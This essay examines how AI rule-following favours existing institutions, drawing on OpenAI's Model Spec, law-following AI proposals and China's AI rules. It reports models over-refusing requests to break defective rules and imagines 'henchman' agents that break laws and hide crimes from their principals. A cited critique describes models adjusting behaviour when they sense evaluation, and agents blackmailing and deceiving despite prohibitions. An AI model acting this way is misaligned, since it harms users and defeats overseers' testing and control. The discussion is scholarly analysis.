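Models may refuse partly because of a general bias towards inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared four models with 285 Americans on realistic dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. The models endorsed inaction more often than the people did. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the models chose the altruistic option about half the time when it required a change, such as quitting a job, but 99.25 per cent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 fine-tuned as a chatbot had a strong bias towards inaction, while the version without this training did not. The bias therefore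 probably came from efforts to make the model behave well. Cheung, Maier and Lieder did not test whether such advice changes what people do.

A later test suggests that the bias varies widely between models. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) presents 218 dilemmas, each in two versions where doing nothing leads to opposite results. In one version of a dilemma, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if asked, and in the other, the friend will do so unless stopped. A model that advises against both asking and stopping the friend is favouring inaction, whatever happens to the deer. The rate of such answers ranged from 6 to 55 per cent of pairs across the eight models. Larger models usually gave fewer such answers than smaller ones from the same family. With Llama 3.1, the rate fell from 49 per cent in the small version to 11 per cent in the large one.

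These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary dilemmas, because Lee and colleagues selected cases on which moral theories disagree. On a random sample from their full set, the average rate was about 17 per cent instead of 30.

An adviser who favours doing nothing protects whatever is already under way, as does a robot whose effects are measured against an inaction baseline. Such an adviser would let a scheduled repeal of the guest limit go ahead, but the tenant's board has not scheduled one, so the limit stays.

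### Newer evidence

Developers have since replaced the models in the *Blind Refusal* study, and the ones that Lee and colleagues tested were already old. Pattison and colleagues have made their code and data public, so others can repeat the test on current models. Until somebody does, the results describe how models behaved in early 2026 and are a poor guide to what any particular assistant will do now.

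Two other studies from 2026 are relevant, though neither repeats the test. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined how models word their refusals. Most models usually gave ethical reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 per cent of its refusals. Some older models, including GPT-4o, mostly refused without giving any. An ethical explanation is more informative than a bare refusal, but it may do more harm when the rule is unjust. A tenant who gets a bare refusal can look for help elsewhere, but she may stop looking if the assistant convinces her that breaking the limit would be wrong.

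*Silicon Formalism* (2026) examined models acting as the authority that applies the rule. Officials sometimes set a rule aside for reasons of conscience, as jurors do when they refuse to convict someone under a law they think is unjust. The study compared GPT's decisions with those of human judges in a car accident case where the plaintiff had gruesome injuries and the law could cap the damages. GPT always followed the law. The human judges sometimes avoided the cap, perhaps because they thought it was unjust, and so did several other models, including an earlier version of GPT.

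Judges who avoid a cap are also overriding a legislature, and a defendant could fairly object to paying more because the judges were sympathetic. But rules have often been bearable partly because the people who enforced them made exceptions. A caretaker who likes the tenant might ignore it when her partner stays an eleventh night. If the board gives the caretaker's job to a model that always applies the rule, the tenant loses that leniency, even though she never asked an AI to help her break the rule.

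## OpenAI's Model Spec and a worker planning a strike

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models refused about nine in ten requests to break defective rules in the *Blind Refusal* test. The company's published Model Spec sets out the rules it wants its models to follow. None of these rules requires a model to defend existing institutions. Many concern whose instructions take priority when they conflict. A user who wants to change something can usually expect help if the means are lawful and nobody with more authority has ruled it out. But rules about whose instructions take priority can still favour one side of a dispute, as the example of a strike shows.

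### What a rule about procedure leaves out

Bushnell (2022), in *Order and the Reason to be Conservative*, develops the distinction between procedural and substantive conservatism. A procedural conservative gives proper weight to what already works for people, whatever they value, and makes sure that a proposed change is a real improvement. A liberal or a green could use this method. A substantive conservative, in Bushnell's view, should want to secure order, meaning institutions that fit together and preserve what a society has learned from its history.

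Bushnell defends the substantive kind and argues that the procedural kind is incomplete. The philosopher Michael Oakeshott compared rules of conduct to tools, which people keep because they have learned to use them. Bushnell answers that a tradesman's tools serve only the tradesman, but many people live under the same rule and want different things from it. Someone the rule hurts has little reason to care that others are used to it. Bushnell asks why an abolitionist would feel obliged to argue against slavery in conventional terms.

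Blackburn's *In The Shadows* (2022) makes a related objection to Kieron O'Hara's conservatism. O'Hara's two principles are that knowledge of society is highly uncertain and that, because change may therefore destroy beneficial institutions, the burden of proof should fall on the innovator. Blackburn points out that neither principle can identify a beneficial institution. If a socialist state had lasted for centuries, the burden would fall on anyone who wanted to replace it. Burke had the same difficulty once the French revolutionaries had won, because by then he was the innovator. O'Hara adds that conservatives respect only legitimate authority, but his principles contain no test of legitimacy.

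O'Hara has replied that conservatism is risk management, and that criticizing an institution doesn't entitle anyone to impose risks on society. Bushnell accepts this but thinks it only restates the problem of how to tell which actions are legitimate.

People who agree to protect the status quo may also disagree about what it is. Bushnell borrows a tariff example from the theorists Geoffrey Brennan and Alan Hamlin. When world prices shift, a conservative who wants stable prices at home would adjust the tariff, one who wants stable policy would leave it alone, and one who wants stable institutions would accept whatever tariff the government duly set. OpenAI's approach is closest to the last. It makes a model's answer depend on what the law allows and who gave the instruction, which leaves legislators and OpenAI's customers to decide much of what the model protects.

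### Who outranks whom

An update to the Spec in December 2025 added principles for users under 18. The update of 18 August 2026 mainly covered relationships between teenagers and AI, false premises in users' questions, and how models describe their own abilities, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The notes for these updates list no changes to the order of authority or the political rules in the version of 27 October 2025 (OpenAI, 2025).

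Under the Spec, an instruction's rank depends on where it comes from:

1. **Root:** OpenAI's fixed rules, which nobody can override in a conversation.
2. **System:** rules that OpenAI can vary, for example by product or by the user's age.
3. **Developer:** instructions from the business or programmer who builds something on the model.
4. **User:** instructions from the person using it.
5. **Guideline:** defaults, such as those on style, that the context alone can override.

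The blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* calls an earlier version of the spec a "deontological" chain of command, meaning it works by rules and ranks instead of weighing consequences.

Root rules are mostly prohibitions meant to keep models from contributing to catastrophes, causing direct physical harm, breaking laws or undermining the chain of command. One bars help with "illicit behavior", including guidance, practical steps and improvements to a plan the user has already made. A separate system-level rule requires models to operate within applicable law, including local law.

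Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model should do nothing when two root principles conflict. Suppose a conveyor belt has lost its safety guard, and a worker asks how to occupy the belt so that nobody can start it. One root principle requires the model to try to prevent imminent harm, and another forbids it to help with trespass. The model could usually follow both by telling the worker to warn her colleagues and call a safety inspector. If it couldn't, it would do nothing, which would favour whoever was content to let the belt run.

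Another root rule bars content designed to manipulate the political views of a particular person or demographic group. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but not posts that exploit the economic anxieties of young people in Britain to turn them against the government. OpenAI also promises, for every deployment of its models, not to allow their use for manipulation or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This promise is in the Spec's introduction, which OpenAI wrote mainly for human readers, so it has no rank of its own in the order of authority.

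### Four requests to ChatGPT

In this hypothetical example, a packer in a privately owned American warehouse thinks the hourly quotas are injuring people, and she and some colleagues have formed a small union. Over a month she asks ChatGPT for help with a leaflet, a strike, a sympathy strike by workers at another company, and a sit-in.

| Request | American law | ChatGPT, if it follows the Spec |
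|---|---|---|
| A leaflet inviting colleagues to a meeting about quotas | Protected | Writes it |
| A plan for a one-day strike over the quotas | Generally protected, though the company may hire permanent replacements | Drafts it and suggests legal advice |
| A plan to call out drivers at a separate haulage company, so that it stops serving the warehouse | Forbidden to unions | Declines to plan it, but can explain the ban |
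| A plan to occupy the packing floor | Trespass, and grounds for dismissal | Declines to plan it, but can explain the risks |

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over their working conditions, with or without a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court applied it to seven men fired for walking out of a freezing machine shop in Baltimore.

The leaflet should cause no difficulty, because OpenAI tells its models to argue for any point on a spectrum of opinion when a user asks. One of its examples is a critique of OpenAI itself. The rule on political manipulation could apply if the packer wanted a version that used the money worries of young Latino packers to win their votes for a council candidate. ChatGPT should then offer a leaflet for everyone instead. The rule guards against a real danger, but it probably constrains organisers more than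 their employers, because an organiser has to persuade a particular group, while a company that wants the town's support can advertise to everyone.

The details of a lawful strike matter. In 2023 the Supreme Court let a concrete company pursue a lawsuit against a union whose drivers had walked out and left wet concrete in their trucks. If ChatGPT warned the packer not to leave frozen food on the loading dock, its caution would help the strike.

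Another rule could hinder her if ChatGPT were acting as an agent, sending the messages and booking the hall. OpenAI tells agents to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and cause little disruption to the user or other people, but a strike is meant to disrupt. On a fair reading, the rule covers side effects, such as emailing the wrong list, and not the user's chosen purpose. A model that applied the rule to the strike itself would keep suggesting milder steps, such as another petition.

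In 1947, Congress banned most secondary strikes, which are strikes against companies outside the original dispute. Breaking the ban is not normally a crime, but the labour board can seek a court order and the companies can sue for damages. OpenAI does not define "illicit", but its description of root rules mentions violating laws, so ChatGPT should probably decline to plan the drivers' strike. It could instead suggest handing leaflets to the haulage company's customers, a tactic the Supreme Court allowed in 1988.

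A packer in Sweden could get the plan, because Swedish law generally permits sympathy action. In November 2023, for example, postal workers there stopped delivering number plates to Tesla in support of the company's striking mechanics. The same model would refuse only the American packer, even if both packers had the same grievance.

How the American packer words her request also matters. OpenAI tells models to refuse a user who reveals an illicit intention, even if they would give the same information to someone else, and not to question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. She may learn a great deal if she asks how sympathy strikes have worked in the past, but she gets much less if she says she is planning an unlawful one. Rawls thought people who break the law on principle should do so openly, but this rule gives them a reason to hide their plans.

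For the sit-in, the packer might point to Flint, Michigan, where car workers occupied General Motors plants for 44 days in the winter of 1936–37 and won recognition for their union. The first judge to order them out owned more than 3,000 shares in the company. If the workers had followed a rule to obey the courts until they could change the law, they would have gone home on that judge's order. The rule gives no way to decide whether his court deserved their loyalty, which is the gap Bushnell and Blackburn identify.

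Her argument should not change ChatGPT's answer, because OpenAI tells its models not to let a user's moral arguments affect how they interpret higher-ranking rules. A user can invent a good cause, and a model can rarely check whether it is real. ChatGPT could still tell her about Flint and what followed, including the Supreme Court's 1939 ruling that a company could dismiss workers for a sit-down strike even though the company had itself broken labour law. ChatGPT also should not report her on its own initiative, because OpenAI bars its models from acting as law enforcers.

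### The assistant on the warehouse scanner

Now suppose the warehouse company puts an assistant built on the same model on its packers' handheld scanners. It instructs the assistant to help with shifts, packing and benefits and to decline everything else. The company is the developer, so its instructions outrank the packer's. The assistant therefore declines to help her with a leaflet or a strike plan, although the law protects both. OpenAI gives a harmless example of the same rule, in which a recipe app's assistant declines to discuss sports news.

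In another of OpenAI's examples, a developer has the model answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI notes that the user may not know about the instruction. By the same logic, the company could go further and have its assistant answer questions about unions as a manager who opposes them. OpenAI advises models not to avoid controversial subjects, saying that refusing to discuss one "implicitly endorses the status quo narrative", but this advice is a guideline, so a developer can override it.

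The Spec ranks legal compliance above developers' instructions, and American employers may not spy on workers' organising or threaten them over it. The model should therefore reject an instruction to flag every packer who asks about unions, provided it detects the legal problem. In a 2019 case about Caesars Entertainment's email system, the labour board held that employers could generally restrict their equipment to work use as long as they did not single out union activity. An instruction to discuss only work is thus legally safer for the company than one to refuse union questions but allow other non-work topics, though the board might treat a chatbot differently from email.

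OpenAI's own commitments give the packer less protection. The ban on eroding civic participation covers her employer's assistant, but a strike vote inside a private company may not count as a civic process. Other commitments, such as openness about the important rules behind a model's behaviour, apply only to OpenAI's consumer products. OpenAI encourages business customers to follow these commitments but doesn't require it.

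OpenAI justifies giving developers so much freedom partly by trusting that those who restrict users too tightly will lose out in an open market. That is plausible for a recipe app, because users can switch to another one. But the packer did not choose the assistant on her scanner, and the company that chose it may prefer one that refuses to help her. OpenAI's stronger answer is that she can still use ChatGPT on her own phone, though she would have to do without the shift lists and quota records that the scanner's assistant can access.

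### Tools for organisers and employers

Good evidence about strikers using language models is scarce, but workers and employers have used related software for years. In 2016 OUR Walmart, a group campaigning for the retailer's employees, released WorkIt, an app that used IBM's Watson system to answer questions about company policy and legal rights. Walmart told store managers to warn staff that the company had not made the app. In 2020 delivery workers for the American company Shipt suspected that a new formula had cut their pay. They worked with a researcher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to set up a text-message service that read screenshots of their pay records. More than 200 workers contributed, and about 40 per cent of them were earning at least 10 per cent less than under the old formula.

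Employers have had more data to work with. Business Insider reported in 2020 that Amazon-owned Whole Foods scored the unionisation risk of its 510 stores using more than two dozen measures, including staff diversity and turnover. In 2022 The Intercept reported that Amazon was planning a staff messaging app that would block words such as "union", "pay raise" and "restrooms". Amazon said it had not approved the program and would screen only offensive or harassing words if it went ahead.

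With both the planned filter and the scanner's assistant, the employer decides what its workers can discuss on a tool they use every day. The store scores raise a different problem. If a manager asked ChatGPT to build such a ranking from store-level statistics, the model would have no obvious ground for refusing, because predicting where workers might organise is not clearly illegal.

### Equal rules, unequal positions

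OpenAI's rules formally treat the two sides alike. ChatGPT should refuse to help a manager plan the dismissal of the union's founders, just as it refuses to help the packer plan a sit-in. But the company can get most of what it wants lawfully, by setting quotas, installing cameras, hiring replacements or closing the warehouse. The packer has fewer lawful ways to put pressure on the company, and Congress outlawed one of the most effective in 1947.

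The same rules would have had very different effects under older laws. In 1925, American courts enforced contracts in which miners promised not to join a union while employed, and judges could order organisers to leave those miners alone. An assistant that followed the Spec could have written such a contract for a mine owner and should have refused to help an organiser defy such an order. After Congress protected organising in 1935, the assistant should have helped the organiser under the same instructions.

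The rules therefore have substantive effects, but they do not always favour the same side. They favour whoever the current law favours and, in a workplace product, whoever wrote the developer's instructions. For the packer, the employer's higher rank matters more than the ban on illicit help. Under the ban, ChatGPT will not help with two plans that would expose her and her union to lawsuits or dismissal, but she can still ask it about the law and the history. On the scanner, she also loses help with the leaflet and the lawful strike because the company ranks above her.

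### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's case for written rules rests partly on predictability. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that a public document helps people tell a mistake from a policy and gives them something specific to criticise. This helps the packer, who can point to the rule ChatGPT has broken if it refuses to write her leaflet.

Models don't always follow the Spec, however. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 46 statements from it, with 20 prompts for each. GPT-4.1 complied 79 per cent of the time on average, and did worse on the rule about political manipulation. The researchers chose prompts that would produce both good and bad answers, so compliance in ordinary use may be higher. GPT-4.1 is also an old model, and OpenAI reports broad improvement from one model to the next in its own tests (Guo and Wolfe, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*,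 2026).

Written rules can also produce perverse results when a reader takes them literally. One statement told models to give only generic advice in emergencies, so the AI judges that Ahmed and colleagues used marked answers down for explaining how to perform CPR. For the packer, a bigger obstacle to predictability is that she can read the Spec but not her employer's instructions to the model, which OpenAI lets developers keep private. A model should not apply these instructions in a way that misleads her, but this protection has an exception for instructions the developer has marked confidential.

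A second reason is political. In March 2026 OpenAI said it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey according to what is good for society, because if it trained them to do so on its own view of the good, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This is a serious argument. The packer might welcome a model that sided with strikers, but OpenAI could later train it to side with employers, and that change would affect hundreds of millions of people.

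It does not make the present rules neutral, though. OpenAI chose to rank the employer above the worker and to make no exception for peaceful lawbreaking on grounds of conscience. OpenAI concedes that deciding what is "helpful and safe" involves value judgements. One of its three stated goals for the Spec is to protect its licence to operate from legal and reputational harm, which gives it a reason to be stricter about an unlawful sit-in than about an employer's lawful restrictions.

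OpenAI could also help the packer without taking a side on strikes. It could require every workplace assistant to tell workers where to read about their labour rights, much as American employers must display minimum wage notices. Under a similar rule in the Spec, a model that leaves out information because of local law must tell the user what kind of information it removed and why. OpenAI could extend that rule to subjects an employer has ruled out.

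The third reply is that the public helps write the rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank alternative answers to contentious requests, and found that their choices mostly agreed with the Spec. It then made several changes, and credits this public input for some of the clearer wording in the update of 12 September 2025.

A survey of a thousand people is enough to reveal a widely shared objection, but it covers a tiny share of the model's users and, if drawn from the general public, may include few people who have ever organised a strike. Majority agreement also does little to protect people whose cause is unpopular where they live. Asking people to rank answers to a chat request is a poor way to find out whether they think an employer's instructions should outrank a worker's. Anyone can send comments on the Spec, but staff from several departments at OpenAI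 approve the final text, so the packer can object to her place in the order of authority but has no vote on it.

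## Proposals for AI agents that obey the law

OpenAI chose its rule against helping with illegal acts and can change it. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that governments require something similar by law, above all for AI agents that do the state's own work. Such an agent would serve its principal (the person or body it works for) loyally but refuse any illegal act, even one that would help the principal. This protects the status quo because agents would have to obey the laws in force. But some of those laws limit what rulers can do, and people who want reform need those limits too.

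### Loyal agents and henchmen

O'Keefe and colleagues consider agents that could do any computer task as well as a human expert. They use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that breaks the law whenever doing so would benefit its principal overall. A henchman may look law-abiding for years, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. Unlike a human accomplice, it would not testify in return for a lighter sentence, and its owner could erase its memory. It might even hide its crimes from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect some customers to prefer henchmen, because every legal constraint puts the principal at some disadvantage.

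The first argument for AI agents that obey the law comes from agency law, the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Under American law, an employee or broker only has to follow lawful instructions. Courts won't enforce a promise to commit an unlawful act, and an agent who commits one on orders is still personally liable. These rules depend on the agent already having legal duties. An AI system has none, so a principal who replaces an employee with one can get obedience to unlawful instructions, which the law never let anyone demand from people.

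O'Keefe and colleagues propose closing this gap by giving AI agents legal duties but not rights, and by requiring developers to build agents that fulfil those duties. States already treat corporations similarly. Founders can set up a corporation only for lawful purposes, directors who deliberately make it break the law violate their duty to it, and courts can dissolve it.

Suppose the owners' board tells its agent to lock the tenant out of her flat without a court order. A henchman would estimate whether she can afford a lawyer, whereas a law-following agent would refuse. The limit on guest nights would still apply to her, but she could campaign against it while living in her flat.

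### Officials who can refuse

The second argument is that if AI agents followed illegal orders, someone could seize a country with the help of far fewer people. Without such agents, a coup needs soldiers, police officers and clerks to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In August 1991, members of a KGB special forces unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

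O'Keefe and colleagues imagine an American president in 2032 who secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. In 2024 the Supreme Court gave presidents broad immunity from prosecution for official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether it would cover such an order. Immunity would make an AI henchman more willing to kill, because it weighs the consequences for its principal, but would make no difference to a law-following agent, because the killing would still be murder.

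The same problem can arise far below the presidency. In another of the paper's examples, a prison warden punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay. If an AI warden forged the note, the prisoner might have nobody to sue. The statute that allows such suits covers only "persons", the staff who acted on the note believed it was real, and in some states the government is immune.

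Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports more than forty scholars' reactions to the idea. They disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would be enough to control private companies' agents. Sceptics pointed to cybersecurity, where insurers pay for many of the losses and have not noticeably improved their customers' security. But few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's AI agents less than it deters human officials. Public money usually pays the damages when officials break the law, a president can pardon those who commit federal crimes, and an AI agent does not fear prison.

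The case for law-following AI is therefore strongest for government agents, and O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when to require it elsewhere. They propose requiring agents for risky government roles to reach a minimum score on tests of legal compliance before deployment. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that the tests should check whether an agent obeys the law even when someone tells it not to.

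Governments could instead keep AI agents out of such roles. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position, but they worry that a ban would make public services less efficient, leave officials unable to supervise powerful private AI, and put the country behind foreign rivals. A narrower ban, covering only arrests and the use of force, would avoid much of this harm.

Unlike law-following AI, it would also preserve the possibility that officials refuse a legal order. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. East German law prohibited marches without a permit, and armed police and soldiers were waiting, but local officials decided not to stop the crowd. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. An agent that followed East German law would have had legal grounds to break up the march.

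### When a regime writes the law

O'Keefe and colleagues prefer law to moral values as a constraint on AI because, in practice, the values come from a few companies. Their example is Google's Gemini, which in 2024 drew racially diverse German soldiers from 1943 after its developers tried to make its pictures more varied. Legislators, by contrast, answer to voters, and courts can settle what a law means. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that in a republic, law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values.

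That argument is weaker where the people under a law had no say in it, and it fails when a ruler takes over the process that makes law legitimate. On 28 February 1933, the German president used an emergency power in the constitution to suspend freedom of assembly and other rights. In March, the parliament passed an act that let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The vote was unfair because the police had arrested many Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, but German courts treated the act as valid. A law-following agent in a Berlin police station might have refused to help Nazi gangs beat up their opponents in January, then helped ban the opponents' meetings in March.

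The agent's method of interpreting the law does not solve this problem. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having it predict what a court would decide, ignoring the chance that someone might bribe the judge, but a regime that appoints the judges has no need to bribe them. They also leave open whether an agent working for the American government could reject the president's own reading of the law, which normally binds the executive branch. Requiring the agent to accept that reading would give the president partial control over the limits on the president's agents, but allowing the agent to reject it would let software overrule an elected official.

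The proposal would have agents obey central parts of constitutional and criminal law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs, such as negligence), and it leaves open which other laws they should obey. It would not have them obey every law, and it acknowledges that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, as defenders of civil disobedience have long argued. Discussing *Law-Following AI 1*, an early version of the proposal, a critic objected that an AI that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. This may be true of an AI that serves everybody, but a president's agent serves the president, who may very much prefer to break a good law.

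Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, including O'Keefe, address unjust law more directly in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (January 2026), a survey of ways to use legal rules and methods to guide AI. They treat obedience to law as a minimum standard for AI, not a complete one, and say that a robustly aligned system clearly would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination.

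They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it democratically. They warn that letting AI systems choose which laws to follow could make the law less certain and less equal, and in time erode the rule of law. But they also call the possibility of resisting law "a feature, not a bug", and think that AI that never resisted could cause even worse problems. As one possible solution, they suggest aligning AI with the human rights in international law, including where a country's own laws violate them.

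### Human rights as a standard

Human rights have an advantage over a developer's own list of values because governments negotiated them. More than 170 states have joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects freedoms including peaceful assembly. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic based some principles in the original constitution for its Claude models on a related text, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but did not do so in the revised version.

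The first difficulty is that the covenant is vague. It lets states restrict meetings where this is "necessary in a democratic society" for reasons such as public safety, public order or morals. It also lets them suspend the right in a national emergency, though not in a way that discriminates solely on grounds such as race or religion. A law that forbids members of one religion to meet would easily fail that test. A careful government would instead require every group to register before meeting, then reject the minority's applications on the grounds that paperwork was missing. An agent that read only the law would see equal treatment. To discover the discrimination, it would need to know which applications officials had rejected and why.

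Enforcement is weak as well. A committee of 18 experts monitors the covenant, but it cannot force a state to do anything, and it hears individual complaints only against states that have agreed to this, which the United States and the United Kingdom have not. China signed the covenant in 1998 but never ratified it. If developers built these rights into AI agents, and governments then relied on those agents, the agents would become a powerful enforcer that no state had agreed to. Someone living under a dictatorship might welcome this, but it would also let a company in California decide which laws another country's police could carry out.

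Interpreters also disagree about what the rights mean. In 2010 France banned people from covering their faces in public, which mainly affected Muslim women who wore full veils. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban in 2014, accepting the government's argument that showing one's face is part of living together. In 2018 the United Nations committee that monitors the covenant found that France had violated the religious freedom of two women by fining them under the same law. An AI agent that helped French police issue fines would have had to continue under one ruling and stop under the other.

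Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave such conflicts to designated courts, so people would at least know whose interpretation applies. But the choice of court then becomes a political decision, and a government that loses in one court will want to designate another.

### Three designs and one banned meeting

England's Conventicle Act of 1664 outlawed non-Anglican worship in a home when five or more people from outside the household attended. Suppose a modern government passes a similar law against a small religious minority, and the country's courts uphold it. Twelve members want to pray together every week. The police have an AI agent that finds illegal meetings from phone location data and issues fines. One of the twelve asks her AI assistant to invite the others. The table compares three ways to design both agents.

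| Design | Police agent, told to fine the twelve | Organiser's assistant, asked to send invitations | Who holds the discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey all law | Sends the fines | Refuses, but helps her petition or sue | The legislature, and the courts that interpret its laws |
| Obey law unless it violates listed rights | Refuses | Sends the invitations | Whoever writes the list and decides what violates it |
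| Refuse to enforce unjust law, but also refuse to resist it actively | Refuses | Refuses, but helps her petition or sue | Whoever decides which laws are unjust, though only to withhold the agent's work |

Obeying all law gives the developer the least power, and it still protects the minority from anything worse than the ban. The police agent would refuse to double the fines or to search homes without a warrant. If the legislature repealed the ban, the agent would stop fining people the same day. But to get the ban repealed, the minority has to persuade the majority that passed it, and its members are not allowed to meet to plan how. The developer also keeps some discretion. Kolt and colleagues point out that someone must choose which country's law applies, and the options include the countries where the user, the developer and the servers are. An assistant that followed the law of a foreign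 developer's home country might send the invitations.

A list of rights helps the organiser most, but the outcome depends heavily on which rights it includes. An agent that read "liberty" as the *Lochner* majority did would have refused to enforce New York's ten-hour limit for bakers, and might have helped employers evade it.

The third design resembles what jurors did in London in 1670. The authorities had charged the Quaker preacher William Penn with unlawful assembly after he preached in the street outside a meeting house that soldiers had closed. The jurors refused to convict him, even after the judge locked them up without food, and a higher court later held that judges could not punish jurors for their verdict. The jurors refused to help the state punish Penn, but they did not help him escape or attack the court. An agent with this design would decline to send the fines, but it would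 not delete the police files or secretly warn the twelve. If it was wrong about the law, human officers could still send the fines.

Penn's jury, however, decided only one case, and the next defendant got a new jury. One AI model might handle every fine in the country, so its refusal would amount to a repeal. A refusal could also harm a minority. If officials in Mississippi had used such an agent in 1965, and its developer had thought the Voting Rights Act unjust, it could have refused to register Black voters. Human officials can correct a refusal like that only while there are enough of them to do the work, so this design becomes riskier as agents replace people.

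The two agents need not have the same design. O'Keefe and colleagues' main arguments concern officials, who have immunity and public money, while the organiser has neither. A government could require its police agents to stay within the law, refuse a short list of plainly oppressive tasks, and report each refusal publicly so that a human has to take responsibility for going ahead. It could leave private assistants freer to help with harmless acts such as inviting people to pray. A government that bans prayer meetings is unlikely to pass such rules, so they would have to be in place before it took power and be hard to repeal. The main obstacle is that developers often sell the same model to everyone, so training it to obey the law in all circumstances would make the organiser's assistant as strict as the police's agent.

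### Agents that only appear to comply

All three designs assume that developers can make an agent follow its rules. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, a critique of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, Hernandez Delgado (2025) thinks this assumption is the proposal's weakest part and the legal part is fairly easy. Spanish law already gives duties to some bodies that are not legal persons, such as investment funds and communities of flat owners. These bodies have their own tax numbers and separate assets, and people can sue them. Legislators could treat an AI agent the same way and take its fines from a fund that its developer had set aside.

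The technical objection is that an agent may learn to look lawful without being lawful, which Hernandez Delgado calls "performative compliance". The critique cites experiments in which models recognised that researchers were evaluating them and adjusted their behaviour. In others, AI agents used blackmail and deception unprompted, despite explicit prohibitions. Those experiments used artificial situations, so it is hard to say how often agents would do this in real jobs. But the results undermine a licensing system that relies on one test before deployment. A president's agent could pass every test and still carry out an unlawful order once it recognised that the order was real. Hernandez Delgado therefore recommends testing for agents whose compliance depends on the context, and monitoring agents after deployment.

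O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent will follow the law. They disagree with Hernandez Delgado about whether it is easier to make an agent follow the law than human values. Laws are written down and courts explain them, which should help. But an agent that follows only the wording of a law will find loopholes, and one that follows its purpose has to make moral and social judgements. In that second case, Hernandez Delgado argues, the developer still has to solve the problem of teaching the agent values.

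Suppose the organiser's assistant responds to the ban on meetings by suggesting three groups of four, in neighbouring flats, with a video link. This would comply with the law's wording but defeat its purpose, since the legislature wanted to stop the minority from worshipping together. Kolt and colleagues hope that AI will respect both the letter and the spirit of the law, a sensible aim for rules on fraud or safety. But under an oppressive law, the loophole may be the only lawful way for people to do what they should have been free to do anyway. An assistant that served the law's purpose would refuse to set up the video link.

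### When AI agents help to make the law

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) argues that the current separation, in which people write the laws and machines decide whether to obey them, will not last. AI agents can already draft legislation, interpret contracts and write opinions like those of judges. As they become more capable, they will also sign contracts and bring lawsuits to achieve their goals. They could therefore help write and enforce the rules meant to constrain them.

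This affects O'Keefe and colleagues' claim that law is more legitimate than a company's values. Suppose the ministry's AI agent drafts the detailed rules for the ban on meetings, another agent summarises the organiser's appeal for a judge, and the police agent carries out the decision. If all three run on the same company's model, any bias in that model could enter the law at each stage. The police agent would then be obeying law partly shaped by its own model. Kolt and colleagues compare the general problem to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the body that regulates it.

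Even if people write all the laws, a single interpretation could spread too quickly among AI agents. Human officials learn of a court ruling at different times and apply it differently, which is often unfair but gives others time to notice a mistake. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent overnight. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing these agents first to a panel of judges chosen at random from across the country. This would make it harder to pick a friendly judge, though it would help less in a country where the government had appointed nearly all the judges.

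Kolt expects people and AI agents to reshape the law together, and hopes people will keep control of the process. Kolt and colleagues suggest restricting what AI may do in lawmaking and leaving the important decisions to humans. This would protect the organiser only if those humans had time to understand what they were approving. A judge who gets two hundred AI summaries a day may never learn that the organiser's group wanted to meet to pray.

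## China's rules for generative AI: protecting a political order by law

China's government has written rules that require AI developers to protect the socialist system led by the Communist Party. These rules are real, unlike the invented ban on prayer meetings, and companies have to satisfy a regulator that their products comply.

### What the Measures require

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*). According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023), the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other central bodies on 10 July 2023. The measures cover any service that generates text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, but not tools that companies and universities develop without offering them to the public. The American order on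 "woke AI", by comparison, governs only what federal agencies buy.

Under Article 4, services must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve values that includes patriotism and harmony but also democracy and freedom. They may not generate content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, harms the national image, or undermines national unity and social stability. The same article bans content that promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, and requires developers to prevent discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex or age. Many democracies have similar rules on hatred and discrimination. But the ban on harming the national image has no obvious limit, since almost any report of official wrongdoing could violate it.

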